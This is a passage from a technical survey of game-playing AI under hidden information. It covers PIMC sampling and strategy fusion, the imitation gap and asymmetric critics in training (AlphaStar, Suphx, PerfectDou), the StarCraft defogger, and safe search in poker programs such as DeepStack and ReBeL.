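Strategy fusion also makes scouting look useless. The planner assumes that it will know what the opponent has by the time it must respond, so spending resources on a scout seems only to lower its chance of winning. The Dr. Dobb's article describes a similar weakness in GIB's method, which tends to put off important decisions. Delaying sometimes gains information by accident, but usually much less than a program would get by looking for it.

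**Non-locality** means that the right action may depend on parts of the game that play never reached. Suppose chance now decides what the attacker has, still with air units in 4 games out of 11, and an attacker with air units can strike immediately and win with probability 0.9. Waiting would give this attacker at most a 0.8 chance of winning, so a sensible one always strikes at once. If no strike comes, the defender can conclude that the attacker has ground units. The defender should then build anti-ground weapons, which win with probability 0.8.

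A basic planner misses this clue, which lies in a move that the opponent did not make. The rules still allow aircraft, so the planner keeps putting them in 4 out of 11 guesses. Both kinds of weapon then score 0.582, and the planner has to pick one arbitrarily. If it tosses a coin, it wins with probability 0.6 on average. A planner would do better if it weighted each guess by how likely the opponent would be to play this way if the guess were right, but it would need a model of the opponent's policy.

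### Why the method still works in bridge and skat

These faults can greatly weaken play. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank and colleagues, 1998) compared sampling with a method designed to reduce the errors, using a large set of bridge problems. Sampling solved 66 per cent of them and the new method more than 95 per cent. With the new method, the researchers also found five mistakes in the expert textbook that had supplied the problems. Yet *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (2019) notes that the best programs for both bridge and skat, a three-player German card game, still used PIMC sampling more than twenty years after the critique.

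Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling*, tried to explain this. They suspected that the faults mattered in some games and hardly at all in others, and looked for three properties that might predict the difference:

- *Leaf correlation* is how often the possible endings just after a late decision all have the same result. If it is high, the last choices rarely change who wins.
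- *Bias* is how strongly these endings favour one player.
- *Disambiguation* is how quickly the set of possible hidden states shrinks during play.

Long and colleagues generated small artificial games with different amounts of each property, 10,000 for every combination they tried, and had PIMC play an equilibrium opponent in them. PIMC did worst when leaf correlation was low. They think this is because its planning then always puts the important decisions later, when everything is supposed to be visible, and treats early moves as if they don't matter. This is the same mistake as waiting for an attack in the example. Bias had a smaller effect. The effect of disambiguation was less simple, because when very little is revealed, luck plays a larger part and even random play loses less.

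In the real games of skat and hearts, leaf correlation was between 0.8 and almost 1, and each player's set of possible deals shrank quickly as cards were played. Results from artificial games with similar properties suggested that PIMC would lose about 0.1 points a game to an equilibrium player, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. A more direct test used 3,000 skat games that were still undecided with three tricks to go, as about 15 per cent are. In these, PIMC's mistakes lost it 0.42 tournament points a deal compared with a near-equilibrium solution. Spread over all deals, this comes to about 11 points in a typical tournament of 180 deals, while luck and other factors produce a standard deviation of 778. The test did not cover mistakes earlier in the game, which are harder to measure because the full game is too large to solve.

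PIMC is much easier to exploit in poker. Long and colleagues tested it on Kuhn poker, a tiny version with three cards, in which no card is revealed before the end. PIMC scored as well as equilibrium play would against an equilibrium opponent. But it lost 0.166 bets a game as the second player against an opponent that knew its strategy, when equilibrium play would have won 0.056.

A PIMC attacker in the air-or-ground game would have a similar weakness. It assumes that the defender will see whatever it builds, so it calculates a win probability of 0.1 for air and 0.2 for ground, and always builds ground. This doesn't lower its win rate against an equilibrium defender, because both builds win equally often. But a defender who notices the pattern can exploit it by always preparing for ground units. A planner that assumes all players can see everything also assigns no value to bluffing or hiding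 information.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) applied the three measures to a much larger game, the collectible card game Legends of Code and Magic, which was designed for AI competitions. Leaf correlation was high, bias was almost neutral, and the number of possible hidden states fell rapidly as the players used their cards. These results suggested that sampling should work well. Without search, Rubin's program won 26.8 per cent of its games against ByteRL, the 2022 champion. When it searched sampled states, it won 51.35 per cent of 10,000 games.

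Rubin also tested whether search made the program easier to exploit, by training new opponents to beat it. Opponents trained this way won about 90 per cent of their games against ByteRL, which does not search, but 62 to 69 per cent against two versions of Rubin's program. In these tests, unlike in the strictest matches against ByteRL, Rubin's program had access to the list of cards in the opponent's deck. The tests also covered only the battle part of the game, with identical decks for both players.

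Part of the success may come from how the program searches. It chooses one plan for its whole turn and tests that same plan in every guessed state. It then looks ahead to one turn by the opponent and estimates the result with a network that is given only its own player's cards. A planner that solves every guess to the end of the game has many more chances to rely on information it won't have. Rubin's result is therefore good evidence for sampling hidden states, but weaker evidence that strategy fusion does little harm.

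Other researchers have reduced strategy fusion directly. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) delays when the planner starts treating hidden information as visible, and reports the clearest gains in games where strategy fusion matters most. In *MAPLE*, a program that shared one search across all its guesses won 88 per cent of its Phantom Go games, compared with 59 per cent for a PIMC-based program against the same opponents. The two programs also differed in other ways, including how they chose their guesses, so the gap can't be attributed to strategy fusion alone.

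### How large the problem becomes

The air-or-ground game has only two possibilities to track. In Texas hold'em, a player's two private cards can be any pair from a pack of 52, which gives 52 × 51 / 2, or 1,326, possible hands. A computer can easily store a probability for each hand and update them all after every bet. This is why methods that treat beliefs as part of the position work well in poker.

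Other games have far more possibilities. At the start of a skat game, a player faces about 43 million possible combinations of the other players' hands. Rubin estimates that a Legends of Code and Magic battle starts with about 2^101 hidden states, or more than 10^30. In Stratego, there are over 10^33 ways to arrange the pieces. Listing them at a billion per second would take about 30 million billion years. Sokota and colleagues explain that the most successful poker methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, so they can't be used directly in games of this size. A program can still sample likely arrangements, but it has to choose its samples well.

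Results from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem, also suggest that hidden information makes planning harder in general. These results concern decision problems with a single agent and no opponent. If the agent sees the whole state, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete when the agent sees only part of the state. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers expect that no polynomial-time method exists for them. The paper also shows that even after unlimited computation in advance, a program probably could not, in general,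 play optimally with reasonable time and memory.

Complexity theorists believe that planning is easier for an agent that sees nothing, whose problem is NP-complete, than for one that sees a little. A blind agent needs only a single list of actions, whereas an agent with partial sight needs a plan that covers every sequence of observations it might receive. Those observations can help it achieve more, even though they make the best plan harder to find.

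Planning becomes harder still for a team whose members see different things. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is NEXP-complete even with two cooperating agents and a time limit shorter than the number of states. It follows, without relying on any unproven assumption, that no polynomial-time method can solve all such problems. This holds even if the agents' combined observations would reveal the whole state, because each agent must act on its own observations without knowing what the other has seen.

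These results concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and none deals directly with an opponent. They explain why no general method can guarantee perfect play from partial information with a reasonable amount of computation, but they don't rule out very strong play in a particular game. Ataraxos, the Stratego program that Sokota and colleagues built, beat the game's most decorated player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws.

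## Training with information that will be missing in play

Researchers can let a program use information in training that it will lack in play, because training games usually run on their own computers, which hold the whole game state. The most obvious way to use this information is to train an expert that sees everything and have a second program copy it, but this can fail completely.

### Copying an expert who sees everything

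Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind door A or door B. Opening the correct door scores 1 point and opening the wrong one loses 1. Before choosing, a player may give up 0.1 points to look behind the doors. An expert that can already see the prize never uses this option, because it can open the correct door at once and score 1 point in every game.

A student that isn't told which door is correct now learns to copy this expert. Every game looks the same to the student at the start, but the expert opens A in half of them and B in the other half. The student can match the expert most closely by opening each door half the time, which earns 0 on average. It doesn't learn to look first, because the expert never looks. A player without the expert's information does best by looking first and then opening the correct door, which earns 0.9.

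The missing information therefore lowers the best possible score in this game by only 0.1, and copying the expert loses the other 0.9. More examples would not help, and neither would a common refinement in which the student plays its own games and the expert labels each position with the action it would take itself. The expert would always label the starting position with a door, so the student would never learn to look, although it could learn from the labels to open the correct door if it happened to look first.

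Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the expert's policy and the student's the *imitation gap*. They prove that a student who copies perfectly ends up with an average of the expert's policy, taken over all the states that look the same to the student:

π_student(*a* | *o*) = E[ π_expert(*a* | *s*) | *o* ]

Here *a* is an action, *s* the state and *o* everything the student has observed. The average can be a bad policy even if the expert plays perfectly in every state.

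A blind copy can also mix its actions in the wrong proportions in a game that calls for randomising. In the air-or-ground game of the previous section, a defender who sees the attacker's build always prepares the correct weapon. If attackers build air units in 4 games out of 11, a blind copy of this defender builds anti-air weapons in 4 games out of 11, but the equilibrium policy builds them in 6 out of 11. An attacker who notices can build air units every time, and the copy then wins 45 per cent of games, compared with 58 per cent for equilibrium play. The mistake is closely related to strategy fusion, in which a planner evaluates moves as if it could act differently in states it can't tell apart.

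Further training does not always correct the errors a student learns by copying an expert that has more information. In an example from Weihs and colleagues, one door needs a code and gives 1 point. Of three other doors, one gives 2 points and the others lose 2, and only the expert knows which is which. The expert always opens the door that gives 2 points, so a student that copies it picks among the three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. The best policy without the expert's knowledge is to enter the code. If the student now starts learning from rewards, it does worse than it would have without the expert, because it first has to unlearn what it copied and then find the code by chance, which practically never happens if the code is long.

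Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, adjusts how much the student copies the expert at each position. It trains an extra network to copy the expert from the student's observations alone. The student copies the expert where this network matches it well, and learns from rewards where it doesn't. In the two-door game, the extra network can do no better than an even split before looking, so rewards would guide that decision. After looking, it can match the expert exactly, so copying is safe. On thirteen tasks, mostly navigation, ADVISOR did better than copying alone, reinforcement learning alone and fixed combinations of the two. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) starts from the same difficulty, that an expert who sees the hidden information never demonstrates exploring. It adds prior assumptions about how heavily to penalise exploring, since the expert's examples can't supply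 them.

The gap arises because the expert sees things the student can't, so copying is much safer when both see roughly the same things. AlphaStar began by copying human StarCraft players, who had also played under the fog of war. Their games included scouting, which AlphaStar could therefore learn.

### A critic that sees more than the policy

Hidden information is safer to use in the critic, the network that predicts the result of the game during training. The reason lies in the formula that most of these programs use to improve their policies, called the *policy gradient*:

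∇*J* = E[ Σ *Q*(*h*, *a*) · ∇ log π(*a* | *h*) ]

*J* is the average result of the policy π, and ∇*J* is the change to the network's parameters that raises *J* fastest. The sum runs over the player's decisions in a game. *Q*(*h*, *a*) is the average result of taking action *a* after history *h*, and ∇ log π(*a* | *h*) is the parameter change that makes that action more likely.

In practice, training first subtracts *V*(*h*), the average result from history *h* before the player has chosen an action, from each action's value. The difference, called the *advantage*, is positive for actions that do better than the policy's average and negative for those that do worse. Subtracting the same number for every action doesn't affect the average change to the policy, because the action probabilities must still add up to one.

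Nothing in this formula refers to the hidden state, and the policy never receives it. But a critic can estimate *V*(*h*, *s*), the average result when the player has history *h* and the true state is *s*. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show that the two values fit together:

*V*(*h*) = E[ *V*(*h*, *s*) | *h* ]

The average result for a history equals the average of the results for each state that fits it, weighted by the probability of each state given the history. The same holds for *Q*, because the player chooses an action from the history alone, so the choice gives no further information about the true state. A critic that sees the state therefore gives the policy different signals in different games with the same history, but over many such games the signals average to the correct one, so the gradient stays *unbiased*.

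Suppose an untrained player in the two-door game opens A in 60 per cent of games, opens B in 38 per cent and looks in the remaining 2 per cent, after which it always opens the correct door. Its average result is 0.60 − 0.38 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.238 if the prize is behind A and −0.202 if the prize is behind B, for an overall average of 0.018. A critic that cannot see the prize would estimate the same value, since guessing earns 0 on average and looking earns 0.9 in one game out of fifty.

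Looking always earns 0.9, so its advantage is 0.662 when the prize is behind A and 1.102 when it is behind B, or 0.882 on average. Opening A has a large positive advantage when the prize is behind A and a large negative one when it is behind B, and these average to −0.018. Training therefore makes looking more common, even though the critic can see the prize. This happens because the policy gradient averages how well each action does across the states the player cannot tell apart. Copying the expert would instead average the expert's choices in those states, which never include looking.

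### Why a critic needs the history too

Baisero and Amato show that training can go wrong when the critic sees the true state but not the player's history. The result depends on what the player will do next, which depends on what the player knows. Earlier methods, including one for training robots from camera images, gave the critic only the state.

In the two-door game, the state is the position of the prize. Looking does not change it, so a state-only critic must assign the same value before and after the player looks. Many training methods judge an action one step at a time, by adding the immediate reward to the critic's next prediction and subtracting its previous one. For looking, the two predictions cancel, so the action appears to lose 0.1. For the player described above, opening a door appears to lose less than 0.04 on average, so training makes looking even rarer.

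Baisero and Amato prove the general point with two histories that lead to the same belief about the state but to different behaviour. The histories have different true values, but the state-only values average to the same number for both, so that number must be wrong for at least one of them. Baisero and Amato also show that the value of a state is generally not well defined for a policy with memory, because it depends on which histories led there, and the mix of histories changes with the length of the game.

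A state-only critic does harm when training uses its prediction in place of the rest of the game. If training waits for the final result and only subtracts the prediction from it, the average change to the policy is still correct. But in a game with thousands of actions, the final result is a very noisy measure of how good each action was, so most methods rely on the critic's later predictions to some extent.

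To test their argument, Baisero and Amato trained agents on eight navigation tasks that require finding and remembering information. They ran each method 20 times on each task and varied what the critic received:

| Critic's input | Results on the eight tasks |
|---|---|
| State alone | Competitive on one task, worse or unstable on three, failed on four |
| History alone | Among the best on three tasks, slower or weaker on two, failed or did poorly on three |
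| History and state | Best or equal best on all eight |

Two of the tasks, called Heaven-Hell, resemble the two-door game spread over a maze. The agent comes to a fork with a good exit on one side and a bad one on the other, and can learn which is which by first visiting a priest elsewhere. Only agents trained with the critic that had both inputs solved these tasks. Unlike a state-only critic's predictions, this critic's could depend on whether the agent had visited the priest. They were higher after a visit, which encouraged the agent to go there.

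A state-only critic is still reasonable when the observation nearly determines the state, as when a camera has a clear view of a robot's whole workspace, because the history and the state then contain almost the same information.

If the two kinds of value agree on average, it is less obvious why seeing the state should help. Baisero and Amato suggest that the state serves as a useful summary for the critic. Learning to work out from a long history what is probably hidden is hard in itself, and the state provides one concrete possibility. They think a random state drawn from the player's belief would work as well as the true one.

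The true state has a further advantage when training compares a prediction with how the game ended. Suppose a card player makes a sensible move and loses because an opponent held an unbeatable hand. A critic that cannot see that hand predicts an average result, so the loss counts against the move. If the critic can see the hand, it already predicts a loss, and the result counts little against the move. Showing the critic a random hand drawn from the player's belief would not help, because the result depended on the hand the opponent actually held.

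### AlphaStar's critic

Vinyals and colleagues gave AlphaStar's critic the opponent's observations for this second reason, to reduce the random variation in its estimates. The critic also received the player's own observations and actions since the start of the game, so it was close to the history-and-state kind. To measure the effect of the opponent's observations, the team trained one agent with them and one without. The first won 82 per cent of its test games on average, and the second won 22 per cent. Neither agent could see through the fog while playing, so the whole difference came from training.

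The team ran this ablation in a much simpler setting than the full system, with one map (Kairos Junction) and one match-up (Protoss against Protoss). Each agent trained for 10 billion steps, roughly a tenth or less of what an agent received in the full system. Instead of AlphaStar's large, changing pool of opponents, the agents faced the same fixed, equal mixture of ten in both training and testing. These ten were the first Protoss "league exploiters" from the full training run, programs trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole pool.

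The effect is very large, even compared with those in the paper's other tests. In the same setting, adding two refinements to the learning algorithm one after the other raised the win rate from 49 to 73 and then to 82 per cent. Removing the opponent's observations lowered the win rate by 60 percentage points, almost twice as much as removing both refinements.

The ablation shows that giving the critic hidden information can make a very large difference to how much a program learns from a limited number of games, but not that a StarCraft program needs such a critic to play well. A critic without that information might catch up with more training, since random errors have more time to average out over a long run. The early exploiters were also weaker than later opponents and probably used specialised strategies, so seeing which one it faced may have helped the critic more than it would against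 a typical human. The figures also measure success against ten known opponents, so they are weak evidence of how easily a new one could exploit the agent.

### Taking the extra sight away gradually

In mahjong, four players draw and discard tiles and try to be the first to complete a winning hand. Each holds up to 13 tiles that the others can't see, and many more lie face down in the wall. In *Suphx* (2020), a Microsoft Research Asia report on a program for Japanese mahjong, Li, Koyamada and colleagues estimate that at an average decision, more than 10^48 hidden states are consistent with what a player can see.

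Li and colleagues first trained an "oracle" that could see every player's tiles and the wall. It played extremely well, but a normal agent could not learn to copy it. They attribute this to the oracle being far stronger than an agent with limited information can be. The imitation gap is a more specific explanation, because an oracle that can see which discard would complete an opponent's hand does not need to play cautiously or keep safe tiles in reserve.

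The solution was to turn the oracle into a normal agent, a method called *oracle guiding*. At each stage of training, the software keeps each piece of hidden information with probability γ and otherwise replaces it with a zero. At first γ is 1, so the program receives all the hidden information, and it falls gradually to 0 as the program continues to learn from its own results. Once the hidden information is gone, training continues with changes one-tenth the usual size, and the software discards examples that differ too much from what the current policy would do. Without these two precautions, the last stage was unstable and brought no further improvement.

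Oracle guiding avoids the main fault of copying because the program learns from rewards rather than from the oracle's choices. In the two-door game, if the prize is hidden from the program in some games, it can learn that looking helps only in those games. It still has to try looking occasionally, and an oracle that has never needed to look may rarely do so. To keep its mahjong program trying different actions, the Suphx team adjusted the training whenever the policy became too predictable or too random.

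To measure the gain from oracle guiding, Li and colleagues trained two otherwise similar agents on 1.5 million games each, one with it and one without. Each agent then played a million games against three copies of a weaker program, with the same starting tiles for both agents. They compared the agents by *stable rank*, an estimate of long-run playing level based on how often a player finishes first, second and last. The agent with oracle guiding ranked higher, but the paper shows the difference only in a plot, without a number. The test covered only the discard network, one of the program's five, because they did not use reinforcement learning on the others.

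The finished program reached a stable rank of 8.74 on the mahjong website Tenhou, compared with 7.46 for a group of top human players. That lead doesn't measure the effect of oracle guiding alone, because the team also used other methods, including training on human games and a new way of dividing credit for a result among a game's many rounds. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues also trained the oracle and the normal agent at the same time and kept their policies close together. They report that this worked "quite well", which suggests that copying is less of a problem when the expert's policy has to stay close to the student's.

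### Dou dizhu

*Dou dizhu* is a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, competes against two peasants. The first player to get rid of all their cards wins, and a win by either peasant counts for both. Players see only their own hands and the cards already played, so the peasants have to cooperate without knowing each other's cards.

PerfectDou, a program from 2022, uses what Zhang and colleagues describe as a "Perfect-Training-Imperfect-Execution" framework. Its designers call the method *perfect-information distillation*. During training, the critic receives every player's hand, while the policy receives only the information a player would have. The hidden cards therefore influence the policy through the critic. The policy does not copy an expert that can see all the cards, as the name might suggest.

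PerfectDou is usually compared with DouZero (2021), an earlier self-play program. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, had the two programs play 100,000 deals, swapping sides to even out the luck of the cards. PerfectDou came out ahead by an average of 0.141 points a game. It had trained for about a quarter as many steps, 2.5 billion compared with DouZero's roughly 10 billion.

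This compares two whole programs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the hidden cards in training. PerfectDou also used a different learning algorithm and extra training signals designed by hand. Fan and Farina's own program, VRPO, shows how much such differences can matter. It was also trained with a critic that sees all the cards, for about as long as PerfectDou, but it beat PerfectDou by 0.152 points a game, a slightly larger gap than the one between PerfectDou and DouZero.

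VRPO addresses a kind of luck that remains even when the critic has full information. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose at random. Suppose the first player has chosen heads. Even a perfect critic given this choice can't predict the second player's, and the usual training method then attributes the outcome to the first player. This problem shrinks in Go as the players improve, but it persists in games where good play has to be random.

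VRPO's critic estimates the value of every action a player might take next, and the training method averages these values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, which removes most of the luck. In three smaller games, where Fan and Farina could calculate exploitability exactly, VRPO was at least 15 per cent less exploitable than the best of four established methods. One of the four, MAPPO, also uses a critic with full information, so the improvement came from using the critic better, not from giving it more information.

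Sokota and colleagues report that Ataraxos, which trains a separate belief network on the true hidden cards, also beat both PerfectDou and DouZero. By late 2026, two programs had overtaken PerfectDou, but both still used hidden information in training.

### When the theory predicts a benefit

Until recently, the case for critics that see the true state rested mostly on experiments. The proof that these critics leave the gradient unbiased shows that they do no harm on average, but not that they speed up learning. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) examine whether they do in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They compare two versions of one algorithm, with and without the true state in the critic, and calculate an upper limit on each version's error after a given amount of training.

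The difference comes from imperfect memory. No program can store an unlimited history, so it works from a summary, such as the last few observations or the contents of a recurrent network. Two histories that call for different beliefs may then leave the same summary, which Lambrechts and colleagues call *aliasing*. A StarCraft program that has forgotten whether it saw two barracks or a second base is in this position. For a critic that has only the summary, the limit on its error includes an extra term that grows with

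Σ γ^(*km*) · ‖ *b̂* − *b* ‖

Here *b* is the belief that the full history supports, *b̂* is the belief that the summary supports, and the bars denote the distance between them. The sum runs over future moments *m* steps apart, numbered by *k*, and γ is now a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later moments less weight. This term is zero for a critic that also sees the true state. In theory, then, showing the critic the true state helps most with programs whose summaries leave out a lot of what matters, and has no benefit of this kind for a program with perfect memory.

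A sighted critic can also increase a different error term, because the policy still has only the summary and can't act on every distinction the critic makes between states. Lambrechts and colleagues note that this may happen even in small problems where the critic can store each value separately. Their results assume a fixed memory and simple linear critics, whereas AlphaStar and PerfectDou used deep networks. Lowering the limit on the error also doesn't prove that the error itself is lower. The theory gives a good reason to expect a benefit, but it can't predict the benefit's size in a particular game.

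Cai and colleagues (2024) give a firmer guarantee for a narrower class of problems, those in which the recent past always reveals the present state, as a few frames of a simple video game often do. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) contrast learning with and without access to the state. If revealing the state takes the last *L* observations and actions, and there are *A* possible actions, a learner without access may need a number of examples that grows like *A* to the power *L*, which is on the order of ten billion for ten actions and a window of ten steps. Cai and colleagues' algorithm, which sees the state during training, needs a number that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But the player in these problems can always work out the state eventually, whereas in poker or StarCraft much of it may stay hidden until the game is over.

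### When copying works, and when direct learning wins

Song and colleagues ask when it is better to copy an expert that can see the hidden state and when it is better to learn directly from rewards without seeing it. Copying is attractive in practice because it splits a hard problem into learning what to do and learning to recognise the situation, and because it usually takes much less computation.

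They model a world where each observation normally identifies the state but is misleading with a small probability δ. How well copying works depends on whether the state changes predictably. If it does, each new observation adds to what the student knows, and the uncertainty soon becomes very small. A student that copies the expert using enough recent observations then loses only an amount proportional to δ, however long the task.

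If the state changes at random, older observations quickly become less useful. The student can't determine the current state exactly, and its mistakes add up. In the worst case, the difference between its behaviour and the expert's grows in proportion to δ times the number of steps, and remembering more of the past doesn't reduce it. Direct reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it searches for the best policy under limited information instead of imitating the expert. It can reduce its error by using more observations, though each one sharply increases the computation.

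Experiments with simulated walking robots followed the same pattern. The experts saw the robot's exact state and the students did not. When the robots moved exactly as commanded, students that could consult the expert about their own mistakes matched or beat direct learning on all three tasks, and took less time. When Song and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the motors, direct learning came to outperform the students on the two harder tasks. Giving direct learning more past observations sometimes improved it further, but did not help the students that copied the expert.

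None of these results involves an opponent, and Song and colleagues chose tasks where the observations reveal most of the state. Copying is less suited to games like StarCraft and poker, which have opponents and hide more of the state. A good opponent randomises, so the hidden state changes in ways that a player can't predict, and it is often worth giving something up to find out what is hidden. This probably helps explain why the programs in this section used hidden information in a critic, or withdrew it gradually, instead of simply copying an expert that could see it.

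Song and colleagues also found a simple way to improve copying. An expert trained with more motor noise than the student would face was often a better teacher than one trained for the student's exact conditions. Such an expert tends to act similarly in similar states, so a student that confuses two of them makes a smaller mistake. The benefit disappeared when the student's robot had no motor noise. The method would not help in the two-door game either, because an expert that can see the prize has no reason to look, however much noise it trains with.

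## Inferring and searching what cannot be seen

After training, a program that plays by the normal rules has to work out the hidden state from its own history. The simplest programs only remember what they have seen. Others also estimate what they haven't seen, and the strongest use these estimates to plan their moves.

### Remembering what has gone out of sight

Most StarCraft bots that follow hand-written rules assume that an enemy unit hidden by the fog is still where they last saw it. If they later see that spot empty, they delete the unit from their records. *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues, 2018) tested this rule and two alternatives on recorded human games of the original StarCraft. One alternative never deletes a unit. The other keeps every unit too, and also assumes that the enemy has every building the game requires for the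 units seen so far.

In a learned program with a recurrent network, such as AlphaStar, training determines what the network remembers. Designers can also build the memory into the input. The Stratego program Ataraxos chooses moves with a non-recurrent network whose input contains the last 32 moves and a long list of facts about each piece, such as whether it has moved, run away from a known Captain or passed up a chance to attack. A piece that has moved can't be a Bomb or the Flag, and one that runs from a Captain is probably weaker, unless the opponent is bluffing.

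Sokota and colleagues found that recurrent networks, or others that learn across time, could estimate the hidden pieces much better with the same amount of computation. The researchers saw no such gain in the main training run, where these networks were slower and needed more memory.

### The StarCraft defogger

A record of past sightings does not show where a unit has gone since, or what the enemy has built out of sight. Synnaeve and colleagues trained networks, which they called *defoggers*, to estimate both.

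The defogger divides the map into square areas, with about 8 by 8 areas on a typical map in the coarse version and 16 by 16 in the fine one. For each area, it receives the terrain, each player's race, and the number of visible units of each type, counted separately for the player and the enemy. New counts arrive every few seconds, and recurrent cells carry information forward from earlier ones. The defogger then estimates how many units of each type are in each area, either now or up to 30 seconds ahead, and which types of building the enemy has anywhere on the map. It ignores details such as health.

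Synnaeve and colleagues trained on 59,060 human games from the STARDATA collection. The replays record what the fog hid, so the training software could check each estimate against the true state. They left out the first three minutes of each game, when players often haven't met yet, and everything after the eleventh minute.

The table gives results on the coarse grid for predictions 15 seconds ahead. For hidden units, precision is the share of a method's reports that were correct, and recall is the share the method found of the unit types hidden in each area. The F1 score combines the two into a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if both are high.

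| Method | Precision, hidden units | Recall, hidden units | F1, hidden units | F1, enemy building types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last seen position | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Never delete a unit | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Never delete, plus game requirements | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Defogger with one memory for the whole map | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Defogger with a memory for each area | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

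Players can infer most building types from StarCraft's requirements, so a network adds little there. Hidden units are harder to predict because they move. The best defogger network found two-thirds of them, while the best simple rule found about half, but more than half of the network's reports were still wrong. Its lead was larger on the fine grid, with an F1 score of 0.48 compared with 0.26, probably because a unit there only has to move a short way to make an old record wrong. Synnaeve and colleagues also tested the estimates in a working StarCraft bot, which they ran with full vision as well. The estimates helped the bot choose what to build but did not help it position its army.

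The defogger estimates each area separately, so its output is not a full belief about the whole map. If the enemy army is equally likely to be in the north or the south, the defogger may show part of an army in both places. A bot that takes this literally would prepare for two small attacks when one large one is coming. The estimates also reflect how people in the recorded games usually played, so they may be less accurate against an opponent who is trying to hide something.

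### Searching over public beliefs

Poker programs treat beliefs as part of the position, as in the card game with a referee described earlier. Researchers call such a position a *public belief state*. It combines what everyone has observed with a probability for every private situation each player might be in. Brown and colleagues illustrate the difference between a player's view and the public view with a game in which two players each roll two dice and show one. Each player sees three of the four dice and has to consider 6 possibilities, while someone who sees only the two shown dice has to consider 36.

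A poker program has to plan from what both players can see, even though it knows its own cards. The opponent responds to a bet based on which hands they think the program might hold, and a bluff works only because some of those hands are strong.

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where players choose how much to bet. The game has more than 10^160 decision points. Earlier programs usually solved a simplified version with about 10^14 decision points in advance, losing a lot of detail. DeepStack instead calculates a new policy before each action. It looks a few actions ahead and uses *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), an algorithm in which a policy plays against itself over many rounds. In each round, CFR shifts probability towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. The average policy over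 all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

DeepStack uses a neural network to estimate what happens beyond the point where it stops looking ahead. The network receives the public cards, the pot size and the probabilities of both players' hands, and predicts how much each hand is worth to each player. Each iteration of CFR changes the policies, which changes the hand probabilities, so DeepStack has to run the network again each time. Moravčík and colleagues trained its two main networks on 11 million random poker situations that they had already solved. DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, which lets it finish each calculation in under five seconds on one graphics card.

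This kind of search can go badly wrong if it relies on a mistaken belief about the opponent. In Coin Toss, the game described earlier, the first player sees how a coin landed and either sells it or lets the opponent guess. Suppose the guesser believes that the first player plays on three-quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. The guesser then puts the probability of heads at 60 per cent and always guesses heads. A first player who expects this can sell whenever the coin lands heads, play on whenever it lands tails, and win 75 cents on average. The best guessing policy would have held that average to zero.

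Brown and Sandholm call a search *unsafe* if it assumes that its belief about the opponent is correct. DeepStack uses a safe search. For each hand the opponent might hold, it records how much the opponent could expect to win with that hand, then looks for a policy that does not let the opponent win more.

Brown and Sandholm's own poker program, Libratus, combined the old approach with the new. It first solved a simplified version of the whole game to get a rough policy, which they call a *blueprint*. Late in a hand, it repeatedly solved the rest of the game in more detail as play continued, and could include the opponent's exact bet. Moravčík and colleagues note that DeepStack differs mainly by solving again at every decision, including the early ones.

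ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues built in 2020, also learned from better examples than DeepStack because it generated them through self-play. DeepStack trained on random situations, most of which would never come up in play, and Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go from stones scattered over the board. ReBeL solves the next few actions of a game, stores the result as a training example, moves to one of the resulting positions, and repeats until the game ends. In a shortened form of hold'em, a network trained this way came close to equilibrium play, while one trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful.

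ReBeL also has an unusual way of searching safely. It picks one round of CFR at random and assumes both players are using that round's policies. A single choice made this way can be poor, but Brown and colleagues prove that on average the choices are close to an equilibrium.

All three programs beat strong professionals. Researchers measure the margin in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, per hand. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable lead. DeepStack won by 492 over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, and Libratus won by 147 against four leading specialists. ReBeL won by 165 over 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had done best of the four against Libratus. The margins can't be used to rank the programs, because the opponents were different.

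The method's weakness is that the input to ReBeL's networks grows in proportion to the number of private situations each player might be in. That is manageable for the 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, but no computer could store a probability for each of the more than 10^33 arrangements in Stratego.

### Obscuro and common knowledge

Most poker methods begin with all the states consistent with the players' *common knowledge*. Something is common knowledge if every player knows it, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. In two-player hold'em, these states are the possible pairs of hands, at most about 1.6 million. The number of states is a bigger problem in fog-of-war chess, where players see little beyond the squares their pieces can move to. They share very little common knowledge, and Zhang and Sandholm calculate that the number of states can reach 10^18.

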